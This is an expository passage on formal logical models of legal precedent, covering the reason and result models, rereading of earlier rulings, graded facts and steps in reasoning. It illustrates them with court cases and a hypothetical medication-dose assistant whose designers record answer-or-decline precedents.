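Broughton gives an American example. In *Miranda v. Arizona*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't use a suspect's answers to questioning in custody if the police had not read him his rights. In *New York v. Quarles*, the police chased an armed man through a supermarket and handcuffed him, but his gun was missing. They asked him where it was before reading him his rights, and he told them. The Court accepted that the *Miranda* rule applied and added an exception for questions needed to protect the police or the public from immediate danger. This met both of Raz's conditions, because the exception only narrowed the rule, and the narrowed rule still supported the outcome in *Miranda*, which concerned questioning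 at a police station with no such danger.

We can rewrite the dose precedents in the same way. Precedent 1 lays down the rule "if A1, answer". To decline the question with A1 and W1, the assistant can narrow the rule to "if A1 and not W1, answer". W1 was absent from Precedent 1, so the new rule still gives the right outcome there. Declining the question with A1 and W2 would require an exception for W2. But W2 was present in Precedent 1, so the narrowed rule would no longer support that decision, and Raz's second condition rules the change out.

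The reason model gave the same answers. Horty, in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), argues that the two models are equivalent in general, meaning that they permit the same decisions. A new decision on ground S requires an exception to an earlier rule only if the rule's reason is present in the new case. The exception fails only if S was fully present in the earlier case. The ranking bars S when both of these conditions hold.

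Because the models agree about every decision, no record of what courts decided could show which is right. Horty prefers the reason model as an explanation. He thinks courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, with each court adding to it in response to the case at hand. In the rule-based account, courts may improve a rule by narrowing it, so the requirement that they preserve the outcomes of earlier cases looks arbitrary. The ranking explains this requirement, because a court that ignored it would be reversing a comparison of reasons that an earlier court had made.

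Alexander and Sherwin's rule model, by contrast, doesn't let later courts narrow rules. The three models settle very different numbers of dose situations.

| Model | Precedent 1 alone | Both precedents, without conflict | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result model | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Reason model, or rules that courts may narrow | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Strict rules | 32 | 32 | 16 |

The strict rules "if A1, answer" and "if W1, decline" contradict each other in the 16 situations where both A1 and W1 are present. The designers could avoid this by writing exceptions into the rules from the start, but they would first have to work out which factor should prevail. The reason model lets them postpone that comparison until a case requires it.

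### Rereading an old reason

So far the stated reason has been fixed, but courts sometimes claim that an earlier decision rested on more facts than its reason mentioned. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. Suppose a court ruled that an airline must carry a passenger's dog because it was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court's reason didn't mention this. A later court deciding about an assistance dog without a leash can claim that the earlier ruling depended on both facts and so doesn't apply.

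Real courts narrow the reasons for earlier decisions. Under the former English doctrine of common employment, an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. Mullins reports that the House of Lords avoided the doctrine by reading earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same enterprise or activity. In the extreme case, a court reads every fact that supported the outcome into the reason, which lawyers call confining a case to its facts.

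In the dose example, somebody could reread Precedent 1 as resting on A1 and A2 together. The question with A1 and W2 would then no longer have a forced outcome, because A2 is missing, and Precedent 1 would settle four situations instead of eight. Rereading Precedent 2 as resting on W1 and W2 together would also reduce its count from eight to four. With both rereadings, the total would fall from 16 back to 8.

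Mullins proves that this happens in general. If later courts may reread every precedent as restrictively as possible, the reason model forces exactly the same outcomes as the result model. In the formula for the gain, r has risen to x, so 2^(x − r) is 1 and the stated reasons settle no additional cases. This is awkward for defenders of the reason model, who usually hold that the reasons courts give have some binding force. It supports an older view, associated with the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart, that a precedent binds through its outcome and the facts the court treated as material.

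The collapse is limited because a later court can add only factors that were present in the earlier case and supported its outcome. Mullins shows that rereading a precedent can't introduce a contradiction into a consistent case base or free a court from anything the result model requires. The original eight situations therefore stay settled however people reread the two dose precedents.

One could save the reason model by counting a missing factor as a factor for the other side. The absence of a leash would then favour the airline, and the later court could distinguish the earlier case without reinterpreting it. Mullins finds this natural for the leash but doubts that it works everywhere. A factor may be missing only because nobody knows whether it holds, and some absences favour neither side. Bribing an employee counts against a company accused of stealing trade secrets, but not having bribed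 anyone hardly counts in its favour.

The remedy also seems to undo what it was supposed to protect. In the question with A1 and W2, the absence of A2 would become a new factor for declining that Precedent 1 lacked, so the assistant could distinguish the precedent after all. If every missing factor works this way, a precedent binds only when all its supporting factors are present again, which is the result model's condition. Mullins notes that Broughton demonstrated a collapse of this kind in 2025. (Graded facts can lead to yet another one.)

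### Mullins's defence

Mullins's own defence starts from the difference between rereading a precedent and distinguishing it. Lamond treats rereading as a second common way of distinguishing, and says that for most purposes it doesn't matter which name one uses. Mullins thinks it does matter, because distinguishing adds to the ranking a comparison that no court had made before, while rereading removes an existing one. For example, once Precedent 1 is reread as resting on A1 and A2 together, the ranking no longer places A1 alone above W2.

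Horty (2025), in the book *The Logic of Precedent*, accordingly classes rereading as a form of overruling. Mullins largely agrees but calls it *constrained* overruling, because a court that rereads a precedent must still accept its outcome on its facts. By contrast, when the American Supreme Court overruled *Bowers v. Hardwick* in 2003, that decision stopped being part of the law altogether. Mullins concludes that there are good reasons to limit rereading to courts that can also overrule. For all other courts, the stated reason would then keep its force and the collapse would not occur.

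He also argues that stated reasons matter even where courts can reinterpret them. A court that declines the question with A1 and W2 need not explain itself under the result model, but under the reason model it must at least reinterpret Precedent 1, because the reason given there is present in the new case.

Mullins suggests that repeated use can protect a reason from being narrowed later. Suppose a second court orders an airline to carry an assistance dog that had a ticket but no leash, and again gives the reason that it was an assistance animal. If courts have to reread related cases together, they can no longer add the leash to the reason, because the second dog didn't have one. Mullins counts two cases as related if they have the same stated reason and share at least one opposing factor, though he offers this definition mainly as an illustration.

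The same thing happens in the dose example. Suppose the designers add a precedent with A1, A3 and W2 in which the assistant answered because of A1. Under the reason model this settles nothing new, since Precedent 1 already forces answering in the same eight situations. But the two cases are related, and A1 is the only factor for answering that they share. If people have to reread the cases together, the reason has to stay A1, because A2 is missing from the new precedent and A3 is missing from Precedent 1. If they may reread the cases separately, they can add A2 to the reason in Precedent 1 and A3 to the reason in the new one, and the number of situations in which answering is forced falls from eight to six.

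Mullins is inclined to say that a court which rereads only one of several related cases will look opportunistic and find it hard to justify itself, but he doesn't think courts are strictly obliged to reread the cases together. This concedes a great deal to the critics. Where courts can reread precedents, the formal model no longer guarantees the extra constraint from stated reasons, which depends instead on the courts' wish to appear coherent. In the assistant's case, all 16 settled situations are secure if the designers keep control over the recorded reasons, but only 8 are if whoever applies the precedents may also reread them.

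### Precedents from higher courts

All these models treat every precedent alike, whichever court it came from. Broughton argues that this makes them wrong about the United States. American courts distinguish between *horizontal* precedents, which are their own earlier decisions, and *vertical* precedents, which come from courts above them. In *Quarles*, the Supreme Court narrowed its own rule. According to Broughton, a lower court can't narrow a higher court's rule in this way. If the rule applies, the lower court must follow it, even when the new case contains an opposing factor that the higher court never considered.

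One of Broughton's examples is *Thurston Motor Lines v. Jordan K. Rand*, a dispute about unpaid freight charges. A federal appeals court thought it obvious that such an ordinary contract claim did not belong in the federal courts. An earlier Supreme Court decision supported federal jurisdiction, but the appeals court tried to distinguish it. In Broughton's view, lower courts may not do this. The Supreme Court has said that they must apply its precedents, however misguided they think them.

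Broughton's claim is about the official doctrine, which he identifies with the norms that judges say they must follow, criticise each other for breaking and use to justify their decisions. Some judges may routinely depart from it. Much of the evidence comes from the Supreme Court's statements about how other courts should treat its rulings, and the Court has an obvious interest in describing that duty strictly. Under his definition, such statements are the right kind of evidence for the official doctrine, but they are weaker evidence of how much freedom lower courts have in practice. Broughton also limits the claim to the United States and notes that doctrines of precedent differ between countries and change over time. The House of Lords, for instance, gave itself the power to overrule its own decisions only in 1966.

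The word "distinguish" may also cause confusion. American lawyers often say they have distinguished a precedent when they have shown that its rule doesn't cover the new case. Nobody denies that lower courts can do that. Broughton's argument concerns rules that do cover the new case, as does distinguishing in the reason model.

To capture the difference, Broughton builds a model in which the force of a precedent depends on the relationship between the court that made it and the court now deciding. A case base would then have to record the source of each precedent as well as its facts, outcome and reason. Suppose a company's central safety team decided Precedent 1 and a product team decided Precedent 2. If the product team must apply the central team's rules strictly, it has to answer the clinician who shows signs of self-harm, a question the reason model left open. Precedent 1 would settle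 32 situations for the product team but only 8 for the central team. If both precedents came from the central team, the product team would face two strict rules that contradict each other in 16 situations, and the central team would have to decide whether A1 or W1 should prevail.

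## How the description of a case changes what is forced

The two dose precedents settle 8 of 64 situations under the result model and 16 under the reason model. Both counts assume that six yes-or-no facts describe every question. If the designers recorded the same decisions with degrees, intermediate conclusions or gaps, the precedents would settle a different set of questions.

### Graded facts

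A *dimension* is a graded fact, such as age, whose values are ordered by how strongly they favour a side. In van Woerkom's ratings of reoffending risk, the dimensions are age and number of prior offences, and a lower age or more prior offences favours a high-risk rating.

A new situation is at least as strong for an outcome as an old one if it is at least as strong on every dimension. In symbols, let F(d) be the value of dimension d in situation F, and let v ⪯ₛ w mean that w favours outcome s at least as much as v does. Then

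G ⪯ₛ F exactly when G(d) ⪯ₛ F(d) for every dimension d.

If a court has rated a 30-year-old with 5 prior offences as high risk, it must also give that rating to a 24-year-old with 10. It need not give it to a 24-year-old with 4, because the order has no rule for weighing age against offences. A factor is a dimension with two values, so the earlier strength order is a special case of this one.

Recording degrees usually makes a precedent settle less. Suppose the court had recorded only whether the person had a criminal record, which points towards high risk, and whether he was over 21, which points towards low risk. The 30-year-old had a record and was over 21, so his rating would force "high risk" for everyone with a record, including a 70-year-old with one old conviction, though the court may never have meant to treat all criminal records alike. If the court records age and number of priors,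 the same rating forces "high risk" only for people aged 30 or younger with at least 5 priors. But this leaves a 31-year-old with 20 priors undecided, although few people would rate him a lower risk than the 30-year-old.

### Why some cases always stay open

A large enough case base can settle all 64 dose situations, but no finite case base can settle every combination of age and priors if neither has an upper limit. In van Woerkom's proof, the person whose rating is left open is older than everyone rated high risk and has more priors than everyone rated low risk. If the court rates this person, the same construction produces another open case with a higher age or more priors.

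The proof needs two dimensions. If age were the only dimension, and the court rated a 30-year-old as high risk and a 31-year-old as low risk, those two precedents would settle every age in whole years. The proof also needs values without an upper limit, but real ages and numbers of priors are limited. With 80 possible ages and 50 possible numbers of priors, there are 4,000 combinations, and settling them all takes at most 100 well-chosen precedents. But elderly people with very long records are rare, so a court may never see the cases it would need.

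### How the stated reason lost its force

Stated reasons might help with graded facts, since a court can say how much of something is enough. Prakken examines this in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, using a dispute over whether a person who has lived abroad for a while has changed their domicile for tax purposes. A longer stay favours a change, and so does earning a larger share of income abroad.

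Suppose a court found a change for a taxpayer who stayed abroad for 30 months and earned 60 per cent of her income there. The court's reason was that she had stayed at least 12 months. The next taxpayer stayed for 24 months and earned 75 per cent abroad. The result model leaves his case undecided because 24 months is less than 30. The reason model ought to settle it, since 24 months is twice what the court said was enough. But Horty's 2019 version for graded facts leaves it undecided.

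In that version, a reason compares a value with a reference value. "The stay lasted at least 12 months" is a reason for a change, and "the stay lasted at most 24 months" is a reason against. The later court can decide against a change because the stay lasted at most 24 months. This reason did not hold in the first case, where the stay was 30 months, so the earlier court never ranked it below any other reason. If the later stay were 29 months, the court could likewise cite "the stay lasted at most 29 months." Whenever the new case is even slightly weaker on some dimension, the later court has an opposing reason that the earlier court did not weigh. The precedent therefore binds only cases that are at least as strong on every dimension, just as in the result model.

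Horty proved this collapse himself and, in *Modifying the reason model* (2020), describes it as a surprise. Unlike the collapse Mullins proved, it doesn't depend on later courts rereading old reasons.

### Weakening one side without helping the other

With factors, a new case can lack a reason for one side without containing an extra reason for the other. For example, the dose question with A1 and W2 lacks A2, the figure's presence in the leaflet, but contains nothing new against answering, so Precedent 1 still binds under the reason model. Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, explains that Horty's version lost this possibility because, with reference values, every loss for one side produces a reason for the other.

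Broughton argues that a fact can weaken the plaintiff's case without strengthening the defendant's, even though only one of them can win, because the reasons for a decision are distinct from the chance of winning. In the bribery example, learning that the defendant did not bribe anyone makes her more likely to win, because it removes one possible reason against her, but it need not give the court a reason to decide for her.

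CATO, the program that taught law students to argue from precedents, treats security measures similarly. Bench-Capon (2021) explains in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* that CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who protected the secret well and another, favouring the defendant, for one who took no precautions. A plaintiff who took some precautions, but not enough to count in his favour, gets neither factor.

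This seems right for bribery and security measures, but someone still has to decide which absences are neutral. Prakken reports a test from Rissland and Ashley, who developed HYPO. They would count an absence in the other side's favour only where a judge has said it counts that way. Prakken also proves that the choice of neutral absences can affect the reason model but not the result model, which already requires all the winning side's factors to be present in the new case.

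### Repairing the graded reason model

The loss of six months abroad is harder to interpret. A 24-month stay may support a change less strongly than a 30-month stay, or it may count against a change. Adam Rigoni's 2018 proposal requires someone to settle this in advance by fixing a *switching point* for each dimension. Values on one side favour one outcome, values on the other favour the opposite outcome, and any in between are neutral.

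Prakken gives an example with these thresholds:

| Dimension | Favours a change | Neutral | Favours no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 18 months or more | 7 to 17 months | 6 months or less |
| Share of income earned abroad | 60% or more | 31% to 59% | 30% or less |
| House at home | given up | | kept |

Suppose a taxpayer stayed abroad for 30 months, earned 75 per cent of her income there and kept her house. The court found a change because she had stayed at least 24 months. A second taxpayer also kept his house, but stayed for 27 months and earned 50 per cent of his income abroad. His case for a change is weaker on two dimensions, but 27 months still meets the court's stated minimum and 50 per cent is neutral. His case contains no new reason against a change, so a change is forced.

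Horty's own repair, from 2020, works without general switching points. According to Broughton, it strengthens the ranking that each decision creates, so that a later decision can sometimes contradict that ranking even when the later decision rests on a reason absent from the earlier case. The later court in the first tax example can no longer avoid being bound by the earlier decision by pointing out that the stay lasted only 24 months.

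Prakken doubts that people can supply the information these repairs need. For example, it isn't clear whether earning 60 per cent abroad favours a change or counts against it, and the answer may depend on the rest of the case. Horty's approach also needs a reference value and a favoured side, but only for each case, not for the dimension in general. Prakken proposes an alternative that requires people to know only which direction along a dimension favours which side. The court states minimum values for the dimensions it considers important, and any later case that meets them must have the same outcome, whatever its values on the other dimensions.

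Here is how the models apply the 24-month ruling to three later taxpayers, all of whom kept their houses:

| Stay and income earned abroad | Result model | Rigoni | Prakken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months, 80% | undecided | change forced | change forced |
| 27 months, 50% | undecided | change forced | change forced |
| 27 months, 25% | undecided | undecided | change forced |

The last row shows a drawback of Prakken's simpler proposal. A court might reasonably want to make an exception for someone who earned only a quarter of his income abroad, but it can't, because the earlier ruling doesn't mention income. Prakken considers letting courts distinguish a precedent whenever an unmentioned value is less favourable than in the precedent. This would in effect add the first taxpayer's 75 per cent to the ruling as a further minimum. He also considers letting any unmentioned value justify an exception,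 but then a court could make one even for a taxpayer who earned 80 per cent abroad.

Rigoni's model allows finer distinctions if someone can defend the thresholds. Prakken thinks his own model is easier to use, though he says realistic applications would have to confirm this.

### Deciding in steps

People often reach intermediate conclusions before they choose an outcome. A parent might decide whether a child behaved well at home and at school before deciding whether the child may have ice cream. Canavotto and Horty use this example in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* to show that intermediate conclusions can force an outcome that the underlying facts leave open.

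In their example, folding clothes or making the bed counts towards having tidied one's room, and throwing toys on the floor counts against it. Tidying the room counts as behaving at home, which favours giving ice cream. Handing in homework counts towards behaving at school. Being inattentive or interrupting the teacher counts as misbehaving there, which is a reason to refuse ice cream.

Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she also threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Her mother, Jo, reasons as follows:

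1. Emma tidied her room, because she folded her clothes.
2. She therefore behaved at home.
3. She misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive.
4. She may have ice cream, because behaving at home outweighs misbehaving at school.

Max made his bed and interrupted his teacher, and he asks his father, Jack, for ice cream. Making the bed is the only fact that bears on Max's room, so he tidied it and behaved at home. Jack can't declare the room untidy, because in this version of the reason model every conclusion needs at least one fact to support it. Interrupting is the only fact that bears on Max's conduct at school, so he misbehaved there. Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school, so Jack has to say yes.

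Without the steps, Jo's decision ranks folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive. Jack has to weigh making the bed against interrupting a teacher, and Jo's decision involves neither, so Max's case is undecided.

Describing a case in steps can also leave open an outcome that would otherwise be forced. Suppose Emma had folded her clothes, handed in her homework and been inattentive, but had not thrown any toys. Jo concludes that Emma behaved both at home and at school, and allows ice cream because she behaved at home. Max has folded his clothes and been inattentive, but has not handed in his homework. If the cases are described in steps, Max misbehaved at school, and Jo has not weighed that against behaving at home, so Jack may refuse him ice cream. Without the steps, Jo has ranked folding clothes above inattention, so Jack must allow it.

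In this second story, the homework only stopped Emma's inattention from counting as misbehaviour; it was not itself a reason for ice cream. Canavotto and Horty, following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, call a fact with this role an *enabler*. Bench-Capon would include the homework in the reason for the one-step decision, which would leave Jack free to refuse there too. The dispute is partly about how to translate a decision made in steps into a one-step decision.

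Reasoning in steps also allows precedents to combine, whereas in the one-step models a single precedent has to force the outcome by itself. Van Woerkom describes one court that rated a defendant over 21 with previous convictions as high risk, and another that refused bail to a high-risk defendant even though he was likely to appear for trial. In this small example, the first precedent forces a high-risk rating for anyone with previous convictions, and the second then forces a refusal of bail. A mistaken rating by the first court would therefore also affect bail decisions that court never considered.

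### Fewer precedents, issue by issue

Bench-Capon estimates how much intermediate conclusions could reduce the number of precedents needed to settle American trade secrets cases. CATO uses 26 factors, which allow 2²⁶ descriptions, or about 67 million. Bench-Capon divides the dispute into issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether its owner kept it secret. No issue depends directly on more than five factors or other issues, so 2⁵ = 32 precedents are always enough to resolve one. He calculates that fewer than 150 would resolve every issue, even under the result model. IBP, an earlier program for predicting the outcomes of these cases, used more than 180.

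The comparison between 67 million and 150 exaggerates the saving, because one precedent can settle many descriptions. Settling all 67 million could take as few as two precedents or, in the worst case, millions. For example, suppose the plaintiff should win whenever at least 13 of the 26 factors help him, either because they favour him and are present or because they favour the defendant and are absent. The result model would then need about 20 million precedents to settle every case.

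Dividing a case into issues also makes old decisions easier to reuse. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a court held that a drinks recipe could be a trade secret even though others could easily duplicate it. Bench-Capon applies this decision to a dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence and no bribery, so a court comparing whole cases could distinguish it. But how the defendant obtained the information is a separate issue from whether it was valuable. The *Mason* court's view that security measures outweighed the ease of copying can therefore still apply to the bribery dispute, at least under the reason model.

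The saving depends on assuming that only the answer to each issue affects the final decision. Under that assumption, a plaintiff who barely shows that the information was valuable and that he kept it secret is in the same position as one who proves both easily. Bench-Capon mentions that courts could instead trade issues off against each other or return to the underlying factors.

He also warns that his estimate treats factors as clearly present or absent. The *Restatement of Torts*, an American summary of the law on which CATO relies, refers to the *extent* to which outsiders know the information and the *amount* of money spent on developing it. Someone must decide how much is enough for a factor to count as present before the count of 150 applies. He adds that the law changes and that any collection of precedents probably contains some wrong or biased decisions.

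Bench-Capon accepts precedents about legal issues but not about the more detailed concepts below them. Legislation and leading cases name the issues, but he argues that the concepts below them come from researchers trying to describe judges' reasoning, and that judges might not recognise them. Canavotto and Horty don't dispute this for trade secrets. They reply that people have to agree on the basic factors too, and that in other areas people often agree on the intermediate concepts as well. In their example, Jo states her intermediate conclusions when she explains her decision, so there is a stronger case for treating them as binding on Jack than for concepts that somebody else reconstructed afterwards.

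### When new precedents undo old conclusions

In the one-step result model, a forced outcome stays forced as people add precedents. An earlier version of the stepwise model, which van Woerkom and his colleagues published in 2023, lacked this property. The problem concerns unanswered intermediate questions.

Suppose a court granted bail to a low-risk defendant who usually appeared for trial. A new defendant also usually appears, but no precedent settles whether he is high risk. Under the 2023 definition, the earlier decision forces bail, because nothing has established that he is high risk. If a new precedent forced a high-risk rating, bail would no longer be forced, even though nothing about the defendant or the earlier bail decision had changed.

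Van Woerkom's 2025 thesis changes the definition so that an unanswered question can't count in favor of the outcome. Under the new definition, the bail precedent applies only once the low-risk rating is established, so there is no forced bail decision for a later precedent to undo. Stepwise forcing can therefore keep the property, but it leaves more cases undecided at the start.

### Missing facts

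Van Woerkom treats missing facts with the same caution. An outcome is forced on incomplete information exactly when it would be forced if every unknown fact went against it. Any other combination of facts would be at least as favorable to that outcome, so the same precedent would still apply. With ten unknown factors, only the least favorable of the 1,024 possible combinations needs checking.

Suppose a verified clinician asks for a figure that is in the public leaflet. There are no signs of self-harm, and the clinician is not trying to get round a prescriber's limit. The assistant doesn't know whether a carer needs the figure tonight or whether a small overdose is dangerous. In the worst case for answering, no carer needs it and a small overdose is dangerous, which is exactly Precedent 1. Answering is therefore forced, whatever the assistant learns about those two facts.

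If instead the assistant doesn't know whether there are signs of self-harm, answering is not forced, because Precedent 1 applies only when there are none. Declining is not forced either, because Precedent 2 applies only when there are signs, and there may be none. If the assistant could never find out whether there are signs, the two precedents would not settle any questions under either the result model or the reason model.

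A gap in a precedent, by contrast, makes the precedent settle more situations. Suppose the designers decided Precedent 1 without knowing whether the user wanted to get round a prescriber's limit (W3). Van Woerkom takes a decision made on incomplete facts to show that the known facts were enough. He would therefore treat the precedent as if W3 had been present and the designers had still decided in favour of answering. Under the result model, Precedent 1 would then settle eight situations instead of four.

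This is reasonable if the designers knew about the gap and chose to answer anyway, but not if someone forgot to record that W3 was absent. A court's silence can also have an obvious meaning. Broughton describes a contract dispute where one party made an innocent misrepresentation and the court did not say whether the other party relied on it. He thinks later courts can probably assume that she did, because a court that found otherwise would almost certainly have said so. If she won, courts applying van Woerkom's rule would assume the opposite, and the precedent would cover people who had not relied on the misrepresentation.

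Gaps can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the designers consider two questions in which A2 and W3 are absent. They answer the first knowing that A1 and W2 are present, but not whether A3 or W1 is. They decline the second knowing that A3 and W1 are present, but not whether A1 or W2 is. Neither precedent forces an outcome on the recorded facts of the other. But if a clinician shows signs of self-harm, and A2 and W3 are again absent, the two precedents force opposite outcomes. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". The designers can still find it by comparing precedents in pairs, provided they first fill every gap against the side that won.

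### When a factor changes sides

The jogging example, which van Woerkom takes from Prakken and Sartor, shows how the model goes wrong when a factor doesn't always favour the same side.

A runner lists heat and rain as reasons against jogging. One hot, dry day she stays at home. The next day is just as hot, but it is raining. The only difference is an extra reason against jogging, so the model forces the same outcome. But the rain makes the heat bearable and she would enjoy a run, so the forced outcome is wrong.

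Recording the right decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she goes jogging in the hot rain and adds this to her case base. The model now treats jogging as outweighing both heat and rain, so it also forces jogging on hot, dry days. This contradicts her first decision, although both decisions were sensible.

Under Horty and Bench-Capon's remedy, she can avoid the contradiction by listing "rain on a hot day" as a separate factor in favour of jogging. Her decision to stay at home in dry heat then no longer settles the hot, rainy day, because the new factor was absent when she made it, and she can record both decisions consistently. But she has to know which combinations matter. Six factors form 15 pairs and 26 factors form 325, not counting larger combinations. Adding every pair as a precaution would also give later decision-makers many new ways to distinguish old cases.

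An increase in a graded fact, such as temperature, can also favor an outcome in one range and count against it in another. A runner may dislike both freezing and very hot weather, so neither "warmer is better" nor "cooler is better" ranks temperatures correctly for her. She could replace temperature with two dimensions, degrees above her ideal temperature and degrees below it, both counting against jogging. This works if her ideal is the same every day, but not if rain changes it.

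### What an omitted factor does

Suppose the designers never thought to list W3, the user's wish to get round a prescriber's limit. Precedent 1 still requires A1 and A2 to be present and W1 to be absent, but it no longer requires W3 to be absent. Under the result model, it now forces answering in eight of the original 64 situations instead of four. In the four extra situations, the user is trying to get round a limit.

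The effect depends on which factor is missing. Leaving out A3 would not change which of the original situations Precedent 1 settles, because the precedent applies whether or not A3 is present. Leaving out A2 would also raise the number settled from four to eight, and the precedent would then cover clinicians who ask for figures not in the leaflet. Adding an unnecessary factor in favor of declining, such as a question's arrival late at night, would make Precedent 1 settle less.

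Contradictions can reveal an omitted factor. Suppose the designers decline a question that matches Precedent 1 except that the user wants to get round a limit. Without W3 on the list, the two cases have identical descriptions and opposite outcomes. A designer who deletes one of them as a mistake removes the evidence that the list is incomplete. If the designers never decide such a case, their case base may stay consistent, and the omission will go unnoticed.

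Leaving a fact off the list is therefore riskier than listing it without knowing whether it holds. If W3 is listed but unknown in a new question, Precedent 1 as originally recorded doesn't force an answer, and the assistant has a reason to find out more. If W3 isn't listed, the model requires the assistant to answer without asking.

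## What "permitted" means and how undecided cases get decided

The two dose precedents leave 56 of the 64 situations undecided under the result model and 48 under the reason model. In each undecided situation, answering and declining are both permitted, but they aren't necessarily equally good.

### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is *weakly permitted* if no rule forbids it. It is *strongly permitted* if whoever makes the rules has also considered it and decided to allow it. If a town council has never discussed drones, flying one in the town's park is weakly permitted. If the council votes to allow drones there, flying one becomes strongly permitted.

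Permission in models of precedent is weak, so a new decision can end it even if no one intends to withdraw it. If the designers decline one question from a clinician who shows signs of self-harm (A1 with W1), the assistant is no longer permitted to answer the next such question. To override a strong permission, the designers would have to change their minds.

The case bases described so far can't record a strong permission to do either thing. Suppose the designers discuss the clinician's question and conclude that both responses are fine. A precedent has only one outcome, so a single precedent can't express this, and two precedents with opposite outcomes would make the case base inconsistent. The designers would need another kind of entry to mark situations they have examined and deliberately left open. Without it, a later reader can't distinguish these situations from ones the designers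 never thought about.

### What guides the choice when precedents run out

Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do, and should do, when precedents don't settle a case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart argued that judges then have discretion, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. In such cases, courts must strike a balance "between competing interests" (Hart, quoted in Caputo). Hart saw this as a choice, though one a judge should make for good reasons.

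On Hart's view, the two dose precedents contain no hidden answer about the clinician. When the designers decided Precedent 1, they didn't consider how to weigh a professional's access to information against a risk to the professional's own life, so they have to decide that now. Either decision would be consistent with the precedents, though one may be much wiser than the other.

Ronald Dworkin thought there was normally a right answer, even when good lawyers disagree about it. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that the law includes past decisions and the principles that best justify them. One of his examples is *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a woman suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a car crash. Earlier courts had compensated people who suffered shock at the scene of an accident. Those decisions fit both a principle that limits compensation to people at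 the scene and one that covers any foreseeable shock. Dworkin says the judge must then ask which principle is morally sounder.

For the dose assistant, that means asking why the user being a clinician outweighed the danger of an overdose in Precedent 1. Perhaps clinicians are entitled to professional information. Or perhaps the assistant should give out figures that people are likely to use safely, and being a clinician is good evidence of safe use. Both principles fit both precedents. If the second is sounder, the assistant has a strong reason to decline, because signs of self-harm weaken the evidence that the user will use the figure safely. But a small overdose of this medicine is harmless, so the principle doesn't make the answer obvious. The second principle also makes A1 count for less when W1 is present, which the models can't represent unless someone changes the list of factors.

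In *Legal Reasoning and Political Conflict* (1996), Cass Sunstein argues that judges usually compare the new case with old ones and rely on modest principles that explain the comparison. They can agree on a result without agreeing on the moral theory behind it, which he calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*. Designers with very different views about personal freedom might all notice that the user in Precedent 2, like the new user, showed signs of self-harm, and agree that such a user should talk to a person before getting a figure. Someone else could start from Precedent 1, where the user, like the new one, was a clinician. The precedents don't determine which similarity matters more, so Sunstein's method also needs a judgment that they don't supply.

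Hart and Dworkin could agree that a situation is undecided in the formal sense and still disagree about whether it has a right answer. Dworkin objected that a judge with discretion holds the losing party to a rule that didn't exist when that party acted. Hart replied that where the law was unclear, there was no settled expectation to disappoint. The formal models identify the cases this dispute concerns but don't resolve it, and designers still need a policy for what the assistant should do in those cases.

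### Choosing freely, then being bound by the choice

The simplest policy lets whoever faces an undecided case choose the outcome, and adds the decision to the case base. It assumes that the first person to face a kind of question is well placed to decide later ones too.

Under the reason model, declining the clinician's question because of W1 and answering it because of A1 each raise the number of settled situations from 16 to 20, but they settle different ones. The table shows every situation in which the two choices lead to different results.

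| Factors present | After declining because of W1 | After answering because of A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, W1 | declining forced | answering forced |
| A1, W1, W2 | declining forced | undecided |
| A1, W1, W3 | declining forced | undecided |
| A1, W1, W2, W3 | declining forced | undecided |
| A1, A2, W1 | undecided | answering forced |
| A1, A3, W1 | undecided | answering forced |
| A1, A2, A3, W1 | undecided | answering forced |

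Two teams could start from the same precedents, each make one reasonable choice that contradicts none of them, and end up with assistants that must treat the same user in opposite ways. This is called *path dependence* because what the case base requires depends on earlier choices that could have gone the other way.

The order of the questions can matter even when one designer decides them all. Suppose she would decline the plain question (A1, W1) but answer if a carer also needed the figure tonight (A1, A3, W1). If the plain question comes first, she declines it because of the signs of self-harm. She can still answer the carer's question later by citing A1 and A3 together, since no precedent ranks W1 above the pair.

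Suppose the carer's question comes first. She answers it and gives as her reason only that the user is a clinician. This ranks A1 above W1, so under the model she is forced to answer the plain question too, which she wanted to decline. She could have avoided this by including the carer in her reason. Under the result model, she could have kept both opinions in either order, because the stated reason has no effect there.

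### Following the most similar precedent

The assistant could copy the outcome of the precedent most similar to the new question instead of choosing freely. This assumes that the measure of similarity reflects what matters to the decision.

Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, tested this policy on decisions about who is medically fit to drive. Experts at the Dutch national driving certification office decide the cases that clear rules don't settle. The researchers used about four fifths of 30,584 past decisions as the case base and the rest as test cases. They measured similarity by comparing two applicants' health records field by field. Identical entries counted as no difference, and an entry that only one applicant had counted as a full difference. For two numbers, the difference increased with the size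 of the gap between them relative to their sum.

Of the 7,630 usable test cases, 2,926 had a single forced outcome under the result model. The researchers tried three policies on the other 4,704. Their published totals imply the following rates of agreement with the human experts:

| Policy for the remaining 4,704 cases | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Copy the most similar precedent | 89.7% |
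| Always decide "fit to drive" | 54.6% |
| Always decide "unfit to drive" | 45.4% |

Not all of these cases were strictly undecided. Of the total, 2,657 contained free-text notes, which the result model can't rank. In the other 2,047, the precedents forced either no outcome or both. Outcomes chosen by similarity matched the experts' in 86.3 per cent of the free-text cases, which implies about 94 per cent in the others.

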